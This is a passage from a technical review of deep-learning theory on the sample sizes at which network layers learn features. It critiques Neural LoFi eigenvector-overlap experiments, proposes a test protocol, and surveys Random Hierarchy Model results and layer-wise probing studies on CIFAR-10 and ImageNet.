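Dandi and colleagues plotted all the eigenvalues for a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, using sample sizes of n = 200, 500, 2,000 and 50,000. In the accompanying talk, they say the leading eigenvalues lie inside the bulk at small n and separate from it as n grows, in line with the theory. They don't report the sample size at which this happens in each layer, and the four sizes they used are too far apart to locate it well, with none between 2,000 and 50,000.

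These sample sizes do not apply to the overlap experiment, because it used a different network. The network used for the eigenvalues has 512 channels per layer instead of 5,000, 3 by 3 filters instead of 5 by 5, and pooling after each convolution.

An isolated eigenvalue is also weaker evidence on real images than in the simple theory, where noise has the same variance in every direction and the edge of the bulk is sharp. In photographs, a high-variance direction such as brightness can also produce an isolated eigenvalue if it happens to correlate with the labels.

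### How many directions are worth keeping

The best number of directions to keep, which was intermediate and tended to grow with the training set, gives further evidence that directions become usable one at a time. Dandi and colleagues measured it in a fully connected network of three layers, each with 5,000 random features. They varied the number of directions kept at the first two layers and recorded the test error for each combination. The lowest errors, as Dandi and colleagues report in the talk, were:

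| Training images | Lowest test error |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.2% |
| 10,000 | 13.2% |
| 20,000 | 12.6% |
| 50,000 | 12.0% |

Because this evidence comes from accuracy on new images, none of the problems with reference eigenvectors affect it.

In a network with one filtered layer, Dandi and colleagues found that the best number also rose with the number of random features when the training set stayed the same. Widening the layer adds no information about the images, so the best number must partly reflect how the random features spread the same information over more directions. This is evidence against reading it as a count of the directions that have emerged. Its growth with n is consistent with gradual emergence but does not show when any one direction emerged.

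The benefit of dropping directions does not seem to be an artifact of the random features. The same U-shaped error curve appeared when the random features were replaced with their infinite-width limit. It also appeared at every strength tested of the ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights of the final readout and is the more usual protection against noisy features.

### Edge-like filters

Dandi and colleagues computed the label-weighted covariance directly on 3 by 3 pixel patches from 50,000 images and displayed its eigenvectors as filters. The leading eigenvector responded to colour. Later ones resembled the contrast and edge detectors often found in the early layers of trained convolutional networks. Several looked like the stencils used to approximate first and second derivatives.

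These shapes are weak evidence of learning from labels, because averaging over positions nearly guarantees them. Consider three neighbouring pixels in a row. After the average over all positions, an entry of the matrix depends only on the distance between two pixels, apart from small effects at the border. The matrix then has the form

| a | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| **b** | **a** | **b** |
| **c** | **b** | **a** |

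for some numbers a, b and c. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1) gives (a − c) times the same vector, so (1, 0, −1) is always an eigenvector. It subtracts one neighbour from the other, which makes it an edge detector. The other two eigenvectors are symmetric. One may be close to a plain average, (1, 1, 1), and the other is then close to (1, −2, 1), the standard stencil for a second derivative. The labels affect a, b and c, and therefore the eigenvalues and the ranking, but an edge detector would appear among the eigenvectors even if the labels were random.

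Results from deeper layers and other tasks show more influence from the labels. Dandi and colleagues trained a fully connected version on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, once to recognise high cheekbones and once to recognise smiles. They then mapped the pixels that most affected the chosen features. For cheekbones, the maps concentrated on the cheeks at successive layers, while the chin faded. For smiles, they stayed on the mouth and jaw throughout. Since both tasks used the same kind of photographs, the difference must come mainly from the labels. The maps come from a single run at one sample size, so they show where in the network a feature appears but not how many images the network needs to learn it.

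### What sorting does to the order

In the convolutional experiment, Dandi and colleagues sorted the eight overlaps within each subset and the eight thresholds from lowest to highest. The curve for the largest overlap can therefore never fall below the curve for the second largest, and the lowest threshold is always paired with the highest curve. Much of the agreement between the order of the curves and the order of the thresholds comes from this sorting.

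Sorting the overlaps within each subset can make directions seem to emerge in sequence when they don't. Suppose eight directions are equally hard to find, and each is either found in a given subset (overlap 1) or missed (overlap 0), independently of the others. The top curve then shows how often at least one direction is found, and it reaches 0.5 when each direction has an 8 per cent chance of being found. The bottom curve shows how often all eight are found, and it reaches 0.5 when that chance is 92 per cent. If the chance rises from 8 per cent at 300 images to 92 per cent at 3,000, the curves reach 0.5 at sample sizes spread over a tenfold range, as they might if eight concepts emerged in turn.

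How much of this happened on CIFAR-10 depends on how much the overlaps varied between subsets. If they hardly varied, sorting did little more than relabel the curves. The unsorted curves would show how much they varied.

Sorting does not change the average of the eight curves. Comparing that average between layers 1 and 2 would therefore avoid the problem and be more informative about the layers than the order of the curves within each one.

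### Swapped and mixed eigenvectors

Dandi and colleagues had reason to sort, because the procedure ranks eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, and two eigenvalues of, say, 0.30 and −0.29 can easily swap places in a small sample. Even if both eigenvectors are accurate, each would then be compared with the other's reference eigenvector, and both overlaps would be close to zero.

Sorting the overlaps does not fix this, because it only moves the two near-zero overlaps to the bottom of the list, where they lower the seventh and eighth curves instead of the first and second. A swap between the two strongest directions can then look like late emergence of the two weakest. Pairing each eigenvector with the reference it most resembles would solve the problem, because eigenvalues of opposite sign are far apart even when their absolute values are close, so the eigenvectors stay distinct.

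Pairs of this kind may be common in Neural LoFi. The outputs of a ReLU are never negative, so the average activation is not zero, and the procedure as described does not subtract it. Let μ be the average activation and u the linear component. The label-weighted covariance contains the extra term μuᵀ + uμᵀ, even if the labels average zero. When μ and u are perpendicular, this term has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. Their eigenvectors lie halfway between μ and u, so they reflect a linear relation to the label rather than a quadratic one.

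Pairing does not help when two nearly equal eigenvalues have the same sign, because the eigenvectors can then rotate within their shared plane.

The remedy is to compare the subspaces spanned by the top k eigenvectors from each sample. One measure projects each eigenvector from one sample onto the span of the k from the other and averages the squared lengths. The result is 1 for identical spans and k/p by chance, where p is the number of channels. For eight directions in 5,000 channels, the chance value is 0.0016. Dandi and colleagues use a similar measure to compare Neural LoFi with gradient descent because rotating or flipping the coordinates does not change the span, and the same reasoning applies to the overlap experiment.

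### Subsets that lie inside the reference set

Every subset is part of the reference set. When n reaches N, the size of the reference set, the two samples are identical and every overlap is 1, even for an eigenvector that is pure noise. Part of the rise at the right-hand end of the curves therefore comes from shared data rather than learning.

For a direction well above its threshold, we can estimate the size of the effect. The squared error of an eigenvector is then roughly proportional to 1/n. A comparison with a reference that contains the subset gives an apparent error proportional to 1/n − 1/N, because the two share some of their noise. If the reference came from other images, the apparent error would be proportional to 1/n + 1/N, since the noise of the reference would be added. For N = 30,000, relative to the true error:

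| Images in the subset | Apparent error, nested reference | Apparent error, separate reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 20,000 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 2 |

The nesting has little effect on the apparent error for a direction that emerges at a few hundred images, but it removes a third of that error for one that emerges near 10,000. If deeper layers do need more images, the nesting would reduce their apparent error more, which would make the difference between layers look smaller than it is.

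The error bands understate how much the eigenvector overlap would vary if each subset consisted of new photographs. The subsets are random draws of 10,000 images from the same pool of 30,000, so any two share a third of their images on average.

Disjoint samples avoid both problems. This method compares eigenvectors computed from n images in one half of the data with those computed from n different images in the other half. The overlap is lower because neither sample serves as the truth. If each eigenvector has a squared overlap of Q with the true direction, and their errors are independent, their squared overlap with each other is about Q². For example, two eigenvectors that each have a squared overlap of 0.5 with the true direction have a squared overlap of only about 0.25 with each other.

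Other studies make similar comparisons. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) defines a "self-overlap", the average overlap between leading eigenvectors over all pairs of runs with different random seeds. It requires no reference vector, and it stays small when the eigenvectors point in random directions and grows when they align with a common signal. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) compares leading eigenvectors from two disjoint sets of CelebA photographs and finds a sharp transition as the sets grow. A few smooth patterns account for most of the variance in photographs, which can obscure such a transition, so the comparison uses a correlation matrix to put all the components on the same scale.

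The CelebA comparison used no class labels, so sharp transitions in eigenvector overlap can come from the structure of photographs alone.

### Were the labels centred?

When Dandi and colleagues define the method, they assume centred labels, which here means subtracting the average of 0.2. Their description of the code gives targets of +1 and −1 and lists no centring step, though the code may well include one.

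Without centring, the matrix equals the intended label-weighted covariance plus 0.2 times the average outer product of the representation with itself. The second term contains no information about the labels. If brightness had an average square of 10 and no relation to the task, its eigenvalue would be 2. A useful direction with an average square of 1 and a label correlation of 0.3 would have an eigenvalue of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so it would rank below brightness. An equally useful direction that varies more among vehicles, with a label correlation of −0.3, would have an eigenvalue of −0.1 and might drop out of the top eight.

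Some of the eight curves could then show ordinary principal components, which often become reproducible with very few images. Consistent with this, Dandi and colleagues noted that the leading eigenvector tended to be a brightness filter at every depth of a Neural LoFi network trained to classify the faces in CelebA by gender. But brightness may also be related to the labels in that dataset, so the observation does not settle whether they centred the labels.

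Centring and using equal numbers of animals and vehicles are both easy, but neither is a complete safeguard, because the same high-variance direction may rank first by chance in two separate samples. Only a comparison with shuffled labels shows how much overlap to expect in that case.

### Do the layer-2 channels mean the same thing in every subset?

Layer 1 always starts from the same pixels and uses the same random filters, so its 5,000 channels are identical in every subset. Layer 2 also keeps the same random filters, but their input varies because it consists of the 100 features selected at layer 1, which Dandi and colleagues recomputed from each subset.

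The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so a feature that is positive for some pattern in one subset may be negative for it in another. Suppose a layer-2 filter adds two features with values of 3 and 1, so the ReLU outputs 4. If the sign of the first feature flips, the sum is −2 and the ReLU outputs 0. The weights are the same, but the channel now responds to a different pattern, so the layer-2 eigenvectors from the two subsets no longer refer to the same channels.

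The loss of overlap can range from negligible to complete. For example, a layer-2 eigenvector's entry for each channel might be a weighted sum of that channel's filter weights, with all 100 incoming features equally important. If m of the features flip sign, the squared overlap falls to (1 − m/50)². It is 0.96 after one flip, 0.64 after ten, and 0 after fifty, even though the layer may have found exactly the same patterns. If the entries depend only on the squares of the weights, flips have no effect.

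Rotations do similar damage, and aligning the signs does not prevent them. The experiment tracks eight directions at layer 1, but layer 2 receives all 100. When the leading eight are already stable, the weaker ones will often still be mixed with each other or be mostly noise. This matters less if their variance is small, because they then contribute little to the filters' sums.

The description of the code includes no step that aligns the signs with the reference. It specifies a fixed starting vector for one of the eigenvector solvers, so repeated runs on the same data agree, but runs on different subsets may not. A solver may still often return the same sign for two similar matrices, and the reported rise of the layer-2 curves suggests that the coordinates became stable once n was large enough.

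The predicted thresholds also provide a partial check. Dandi and colleagues calculated the layer-2 thresholds from the reference set, where the layer-1 directions are accurate. If unstable coordinates had delayed the layer-2 curves by a factor of a hundred, the curves should have been far from the predictions. A delay by a factor of two or three could easily go unnoticed, because the predictions are only approximate.

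This problem will usually lower the overlaps at layer 2. If the curves for layer 2 rose later than those for layer 1, the shifting coordinates might be the cause, but they could not easily explain curves that rose at the same point or earlier.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to compute the layer-1 directions once, from a separate set of images, and keep them fixed while n varies at layer 2. This measures how many images layer 2 needs when its input is already good. The other is to recompute everything but compare features instead of eigenvectors, by passing the same new images through both versions of the network and correlating the resulting features over all images and positions. Rotating or flipping the incoming features makes little difference to this comparison if the random layer is wide, because every rotation of a set of Gaussian random weights is equally likely.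 The comparison measures how many images the whole network needs before its layer-2 features become reproducible, including any delay caused by layer 1.

### A protocol for an overlap test

The following version fits within CIFAR-10 and avoids these problems.

1. Set aside 10,000 training images, with equal numbers of animals and vehicles. Use them to compute the fixed layer-1 directions, and to group eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the same sign and similar size. Decide on the groups before looking at any overlaps.
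2. Divide the other 40,000 training images into disjoint subsets of n images, for values of n spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. At n = 500 this gives 80 subsets and 3,160 pairs, and at n = 20,000 it gives one pair. Repeat with new random divisions at large n.
3. Centre the labels within each subset and subtract the average activation. Use the same random filters everywhere.
4. For each pair of subsets, compute the subspace overlap of every group. For eigenvectors that stand alone, pair each with its closest match and do not sort the results.
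5. Run layer 2 once with the fixed layer-1 directions and once with everything recomputed. In the second run, compare features on the 10,000 test images instead of comparing eigenvectors.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the labels shuffled, and plot those overlaps alongside the real ones.
7. For each group, report the smallest n at which the overlap exceeds both the shuffled-label result and a cut-off chosen in advance. A cut-off of 0.25 between disjoint samples corresponds to about 0.5 against the true direction. Use the same cut-off at both layers, and repeat the whole test with several draws of the random filters to see whether any difference between the layers persists.

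## Synthetic data with a known hierarchy: do layers learn at different sample sizes?

Nobody knows which intermediate features a network should find in CIFAR-10, so the overlap experiment used eigenvectors from a larger sample instead. With synthetic data, researchers can generate inputs from class labels through a chain of hidden features. They then know those features for every input and can check the sample size at which each layer learns them. In the best-studied task of this kind, all the layers learn them at the same sample size.

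### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial classification task whose inputs are strings of symbols. The generator picks one of n_c classes and replaces it with s high-level features, then replaces each of those with s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. By analogy, a dog might become a head and a body, the head ears and a muzzle, and the ears edges.

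Each level has a vocabulary of v features, and each feature can be represented by any of m groups. These groups are synonyms, so exchanging one for another changes the input but not the class. The generator assigns groups to features at random and keeps this assignment fixed for the whole dataset. No group belongs to two features, so the input always determines the class.

Suppose there are eight classes and three levels, with eight features per level, and each class or feature can be replaced by any of eight pairs of features from the level below. To generate a string, we replace the class with one of its pairs, replace each feature in that pair with one of its own pairs, and then replace each of the resulting four features in the same way. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with eight options each and produces a string of eight symbols. There are 8⁷ possible strings per class, and about 16.8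 million across all eight classes.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, whose filters cover exactly one group at a time. They counted the task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing, a threshold of 8.75 per cent with eight classes. This took about n_c mᴸ training examples, which in the example is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Two-layer fully connected networks needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, which soon becomes impractical as the strings get longer.

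### Measuring what each layer ignores

To compute what they call synonymic sensitivity, Cagnetta and colleagues replace all of an input's groups at one level with random synonyms and record the squared change in a layer's activations. They then divide the average change by the average squared difference between the layer's activations for two unrelated inputs. The result is 0 if the swap doesn't change the activations and 1 if it changes them as much as replacing the whole input would.

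They measured this for every layer and every level in the example above, with training sets of increasing size. Wherever the sensitivity fell, it fell at the same training set size, and the test error fell with it. The levels differed only in where the invariance appeared:

| Synonyms exchanged | First layer that ignores the swap | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of input symbols (level 1) | 2 | Around 4,096 examples |
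| Pairs one level up (level 2) | 3 | The same |
| Pairs just below the class (level 3) | 4, the output | The same |

In this task, then, the features are staggered in depth but not in sample size.

The offset of one layer arises because the network needs a nonlinear step before it can give the same output for all synonyms of a feature. A linear filter generally cannot do this alone, because its 16 weights would have to satisfy 56 equations to give matching outputs for the eight synonyms of each of the eight features.

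Training stopped when the training loss reached 0.001 rather than after a fixed number of passes, which helps separate the effect of sample size from that of training time. The results are averages over ten random sets of rules and initial weights.

However, low sensitivity doesn't show what information a layer keeps. The output layer is also insensitive to swaps of input symbols, but it retains only the class. Checking whether layer 2 still distinguishes the eight hidden features would require a probe for them.

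### Why the levels are learned together

Cagnetta and colleagues base their explanation on how often each pair of symbols occurs at a given position in the string in each class. Within each class, synonyms occur equally often, apart from chance variation, because the class influences the pair only through the feature above it. Pairs that belong to different features usually have different frequencies because the rules are random. A learner can therefore use these counts to group synonyms without observing the hidden features.

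With 4,096 training examples, each of the 64 possible pairs occurs at a given position about 64 times, or eight times per class. Chance shifts a count of eight by about √8, or 2.8. The real differences between pairs are just as large. A class can reach that position through 8³ = 512 equally likely chains of choices, which the random rules scatter over the 64 pairs, so each pair receives eight chains, give or take 2.8. Signal and noise are therefore equal at 4,096 examples. With general parameters, the same calculation shows that they are equal at n_c mᴸ examples.

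Once the learner has grouped the input pairs, it can treat each pair as a single symbol. This leaves the same task with one fewer level, which needs only 8 × 8² = 512 examples, and the level after that needs 64. The training set already contains 4,096, so the learner can learn the rest of the hierarchy without more data. Although the levels differ greatly in difficulty, they appear together because the hardest one is at the bottom and delays all the others, much as the first step delayed the second in the two-stage Gaussian model.

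Several experiments support this account. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that in a two-layer network reading a single group of symbols, the first step of gradient descent depends on the data only through these counts. The sensitivity of its hidden layer dropped from near 1 to near 0 at around n_c mᴸ examples, as predicted. They also built a version of the task in which every group is equally common in every class, at every level. Convolutional networks with the ideal architecture then did little better than guessing, even when their training set contained more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. (The failure was clearest with vocabularies of more than two symbols.)

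They also tested networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move and the layers learn no new features. These networks never solved the task, but at sample sizes well below n_c mᴸ their test error matched that of ordinary networks. Accuracy slightly better than guessing can therefore come from weak local cues, so it does not show that the layers have begun to find the hidden features.

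The threshold also depends on the training method. An algorithm that alternates single gradient steps with explicit clustering needs about √n_c × mᴸ samples, or roughly 1,450 in the example, because it compares frequencies in all classes at once.

### Proofs for deep networks

The 2023 results combined experiments with a calculation for one layer. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole hierarchy from about mᴸ examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. Each layer learns to predict the class from the first group of symbols at its level, so its output approximates the probability of each class given that group. Synonyms have the same class probabilities, so the next layer can use this output in place of the hidden feature.

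The theorem assumes that groups that are not synonyms have measurably different class probabilities. The required difference shrinks as m^(−l/2), where l is the number of levels below the label, so the signal is weakest at the input. Ren and colleagues proved that random rules satisfy this condition when m, s and the vocabulary grow slowly with the length of the input.

This confirms that the bottom level is the bottleneck, but it does not prove that layers learn simultaneously in ordinary training. The procedure trains the layers one at a time from the input upward, using new examples for each and ignoring all later layers. The result is also only an upper bound. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, can learn a different class of hierarchical tasks when trained layer by layer.

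### What makes levels emerge one after another

The order can change completely with the training target, even on the same data. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) explains this by distance in the tree. Each unknown rule on the path between a feature and the training target weakens their correlation and raises the number of examples needed by a factor of m.

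A class label is at the top of the tree, furthest from the features nearest the input. If the network is instead trained to fill in a missing symbol, the target is at the bottom, so the lowest hidden features are the easiest to find, and hidden level l needs about v m^(l+2) examples. The network can also be trained to predict its own representation of neighbouring parts of the input, as in data2vec. The target then moves up the tree along with the features, so every level needs about v m³ examples.

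The table compares the three for a hierarchy with L = 4, n_c = v = 8, m = 4 and groups of two, setting the unknown constants to 1. (With m = 8, all strings would be equally likely and a missing symbol would be unpredictable.)

| Hidden level, from the input up | Class label | Missing symbol | Own representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 2,048 (512 if level 1 is known) | 2,048 | 512 |
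| 3 | 2,048 (128 if level 2 is known) | 8,192 | 512 |

Experiments agree with the predicted growth rates, though the constants are uncertain. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) predicts that the test loss of a network trained on next-symbol prediction jumps at a series of sample sizes, each time a deeper hidden feature emerges. Korchinski and colleagues report that networks trained to predict symbols learn in these stages. For a network that predicts its own representations, they measured an exponent of 2.9 for m, close to the predicted 3.

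Features within one level can also emerge at different sample sizes. In the original model all m synonyms are equally common, but real features vary widely in frequency. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) gives the k-th rule at one level a frequency f_k proportional to 1/k^(1+a). Each rule then has its own sample-size threshold, v mᴸ⁻¹/f_k. With v = m = 8, L = 3 and a = 1, the most common rule needs about 780 examples and the rarest about 50,000. If all rules were equally common, each would need 4,096.

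The test error of deep convolutional networks changed accordingly, from a sudden drop at one sample size to a long, gradual decline. The curve had a similar shape whether the unequal rules were at the bottom or the top of the hierarchy. Because the experiments tracked test error and not individual layers, they support the idea that the network learns features at different sample sizes but do not show the order in which layers learn.

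A level emerges after the one below it only if it needs more examples than that lower level, even when the lower level is already known. This never happens in the Random Hierarchy Model with class labels, even if the levels have different numbers of synonyms. If the three levels have m₁, m₂ and m₃ synonyms from the bottom up, the lowest needs n_c m₁m₂m₃ examples, and the next always needs fewer, n_c m₂m₃. Whether levels emerge separately therefore depends on how strongly the features at each level correlate with the training target and how unequal the features within a level are.

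Layers could therefore still learn at different sample sizes on photographs, even with class labels. A blue background may correlate strongly with "vehicle" without any intermediate features, so a first-layer direction for it could emerge from a few hundred images. If a combination of textures in the second layer correlates more weakly with the label, it could emerge only with many more images. The Random Hierarchy Model excludes this case because its low-level features always correlate most weakly with the label.

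### Blank space and small shifts

In a photograph, an ear can move by a few pixels without changing the class, but in the original model every symbol has a fixed position. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, allow such shifts by placing each feature, at every level, anywhere in a small block with s₀ blank positions. Small shifts then leave the correct class unchanged, as does exchanging synonyms.

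The blanks increase the number of examples needed. Tomasini and Wyart compared convolutional networks with locally connected ones, which have the same small filters but learn separate weights for each position. For the locally connected networks, the number of examples needed grew by a factor of (s₀ + 1)ᴸ, because a given weight receives a blank input most of the time. For the convolutional networks, the factor was only (s₀ + 1)², regardless of depth, which they could not explain. With three blanks per feature (s₀ = 3) and four levels (L = 4), the factors are 256 and 16.

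The sparse model again showed simultaneous learning. Networks became insensitive to synonyms and to shifts at about the same training set size, which was also the size at which they learned the task. In networks whose layers matched the hierarchy, this happened for all levels "in one go". As before, the explanation is that all shifted versions of a group have the same correlation with the class as its synonyms do.

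"The same training set size" is approximate here. Tomasini and Wyart compared the curves by recording where each one crossed a cut-off, and they adjusted the cut-offs to the shape of the curves. For sensitivity to synonyms in convolutional networks, the cut-offs ranged from 20 to 50 per cent. This method is precise enough to show that the sample sizes grow together as the task gets harder, but it could hide a difference of perhaps a factor of two between two kinds of invariance.

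They also trained standard image architectures (VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet) on the sparse data. These networks have many more layers than the hierarchy has levels, and their filters do not line up with its groups. Sensitivity to synonyms and to shifts still declined together with the test error, and both sensitivities became small 80 per cent of the way through each network's layers. But they exchanged only the lowest-level synonyms, so the test does not show whether a standard network learns all the levels at once.

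The evidence from real images is more limited. Among standard architectures trained on CIFAR-10, those that respond less to small smooth deformations of the image have lower test error, and this response weakens as the training set grows. The sparse model reproduces both patterns. However, both describe the whole network and would look much the same if its layers had learned at different sample sizes.

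### Does weight sharing favour the early layers?

Pooling leaves later layers with fewer positions than early ones. Depending on the task, each position may count as additional data. If it does, early layers have an advantage unrelated to the difficulty of their features.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer trained to imitate a convolutional network. When the inputs at different positions were uncorrelated, the convolutional network followed the same learning curve as a locally connected one, but faster by a factor of exactly the number of positions. Each training step used a new example, so it also needed fewer examples by the same factor. The number of examples needed grew as D, the number of channels at each position, when the filters were the right size, and as D log D when they were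 larger than necessary.

By contrast, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that weight sharing does not reduce the number of samples needed for the first gradient step in the Random Hierarchy Model. A pair of symbols that indicates one class at the start of the string may indicate another at the end, so averaging over positions shrinks the signal by the same factor as the noise. In Mori and Weber's task, the same filter is correct at every position, so averaging preserves the signal.

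Photographs probably lie between these cases. Blue sky is evidence for "vehicle" in many positions, but neighbouring patches are strongly correlated, and Mori and Weber found that such correlations can reduce the advantage of sharing. When the labels were noisy and both networks used the same learning rate, the locally connected network had the lower final error, but the convolutional network did better in the long run when each used its best learning rate. Their networks have a single hidden layer, so we still don't know how large any advantage for early layers would be in a deep network.

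### How photographs differ

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) lists the fixed, regular tree and the random rules among the simplifying assumptions of the Random Hierarchy Model. Both assumptions affect when each layer learns. In a photograph, a wheel may fill the frame or cover three pixels, so the same part can belong to different levels in different images. Parts also hide one another, and a brown patch may be fur, bark or carpet. In the model, each group of symbols has one meaning, so once a learner has solved one level, the next level receives input without errors. If the lower features remain ambiguous, errors will carry over to the higher levels, which may then need more data.

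The symbols also lack the uneven variance of real pixels, and none of them corresponds to brightness. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) show in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* that uneven variance can affect learning even when it carries no information about the label. They split images into waves of different frequencies and separated each wave's strength (amplitude) from its position (phase), which encodes edges. A small network trained to distinguish photographs of cotton and lace relied first on amplitudes and only later on phases.

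They then proved that if all directions have equal variance, a single artificial neuron needs on the order of N³ examples to learn a class difference that lies only in the phases, where N is the number of pixels. With the steeply falling spectrum of natural images, the number of examples needed can be almost proportional to N. Experiments with deep convolutional networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 confirmed that the spectrum speeds up learning. Sample sizes measured on data without such a spectrum may therefore be wrong by a large factor for photographs, and the factor may differ between layers.

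Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the sample size needed for CIFAR-10. They assumed ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, and obtained roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images, comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in CIFAR-10. With four levels, the same formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000 images, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model describes photographs.

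A direct test would swap synonyms in real images and record which layers respond at each training set size. Tomasini and Wyart note that no procedure for this exists yet. They suggest using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Adding a little noise to a photograph and then removing it should change only fine details, while adding more should replace larger parts. The edited images would still need checking, because a change that alters the class or affects several levels at once is not a synonym swap.

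## Networks trained by backpropagation: which layers settle first

The experiments in this section train ordinary convolutional networks by backpropagation on photographs, without the simplified training of Neural LoFi or the simplified data of the Random Hierarchy Model. With no known features to look for, researchers rely on less direct measurements, such as how accurately a probe can predict the class from each layer, or how much a layer's representation is still changing. Most of these experiments follow one network through training. A few vary the data, and those are more directly relevant to sample size.

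### Features learned from a single photograph

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, measured how much each layer benefits from training on more distinct images. They used self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves rather than from human labels. One of their three methods, RotNet, trains a network to tell whether a photograph is upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

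The design keeps the amount of training constant. Asano and colleagues started from one, ten or 1,000 source images and filled the training set up to its usual size with altered copies: random crops at different scales, small rotations, and changes of colour and contrast. The number of different images therefore varied while the size of the training set did not. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe on each layer to recognise the ImageNet classes, using the full set of labels. The RotNet probes reached these accuracies, in per cent:

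| Source images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 30.7 | 32.6 | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| 1,000 | 21.0 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 29.4 |
| 1,281,167 | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Training on a single photograph improves layer 1 over random weights as much as training on the full dataset does. The single photograph gives 90 per cent of the full dataset's improvement at layer 2, 63 per cent at layer 3, 52 per cent at layer 4 and 35 per cent at layer 5. With 1,000 photographs, the figures for layers 3, 4 and 5 rise to 90, 81 and 68 per cent, so deeper layers gain more from additional images.

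The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and a different method, a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The training data came from a single drawing with about as many pixels as 132 CIFAR images. Probe accuracy at layer 1 was 0.4 points higher than with training on all 50,000 photographs, but it was 0.7, 1.7 and 5.7 points lower at layers 2, 3 and 4.

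A single image gives different layers different sample sizes. AlexNet's first filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, and the photograph used for the table measures 2,560 by 1,920, so it contains about 40,000 separate patches of that size but only one scene. Cropping and rescaling the photograph produce many varied edges and textures, but they cannot add kinds of objects that it does not show. The CIFAR-10 experiments support this reading. When Asano and colleagues trained on unaltered copies of the drawing, the probes did hardly better than on random weights (57.9 against 57.8 per cent at layer 1). Random rescaling alone raised the first layer's score to 67.9 per cent, more than any other single alteration.

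The layers also don't learn independently. Layer 5's input comes through layers 1 to 4, so its poor score with one photograph may partly reflect small shortfalls in those layers. And because the training used no labels, the experiment concerns features useful for images in general. Learning a direction that predicts "animal" might take more or fewer images when the training uses labels.

A further experiment shows that probe accuracy can make two layers look more alike than they are. Asano and colleagues trained a network on one photograph, froze its first two layers, and retrained the rest on ImageNet with labels. Accuracy was 49.5 to 52.5 per cent, depending on the method, compared with 59.4 per cent for a fully trained network and 42.6 per cent with random first layers. After training on one photograph, the first two layers therefore still lacked some features that the later layers could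 have used.

### Training on subsets of CIFAR-10

In *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a standard architecture with connections that skip some layers, on labelled subsets of CIFAR-10. They split the activity of the last hidden layer, which has 512 channels, into perpendicular features ranked by size, and calculated how many of these features the network's answers depend on.

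Between 1,000 and 5,000 training images, the network's answers went from drawing on many features to depending almost entirely on the ten largest, the minimum for ten classes. At about the same point, the test error began to fall faster with each increase in the training set. This did not happen with a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide version of the same network and learns no features.

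This is an emergence point in terms of sample size, measured in an ordinary convolutional network, but it is limited as evidence about concepts. It may depend partly on the layer's width. With fewer images than the layer has channels, the final readout can fit the training labels without any change in the features, and Nam and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks trained on small sets use more features. They also found that networks can reach the ten-feature state on random data, so reaching it does not show that the ten features are the right ones. They always trained for 200 passes, so smaller training sets also meant fewer weight updates, although they report that the losses had converged.

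Most importantly for this question, the measurement covers only one layer. Asano and colleagues compared layers in networks trained without labels. Nam and colleagues used labels but did not compare layers across subsets. It would be straightforward to combine the two designs by training on labelled subsets of different sizes and applying the same measure at every layer.

### Where networks memorise

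In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) corrupted the training data by giving random labels to some of the images (half of the images in one set of experiments). Their main results are for VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Nothing in an image predicts a random label, so the network can learn that label only by memorising the image.

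To find where this happens, they measured how easily a linear boundary could separate whole classes at each layer. They did this twice for the mislabelled images, grouping them once by false label and once by true label. When test accuracy peaked, the deeper layers separated these images by their true classes, even though training had used only their false labels. Grouped by false label, the images were about as inseparable as the measure allows. By the end of training, the last few layers grouped the images by false label instead, while the early layers had barely changed.

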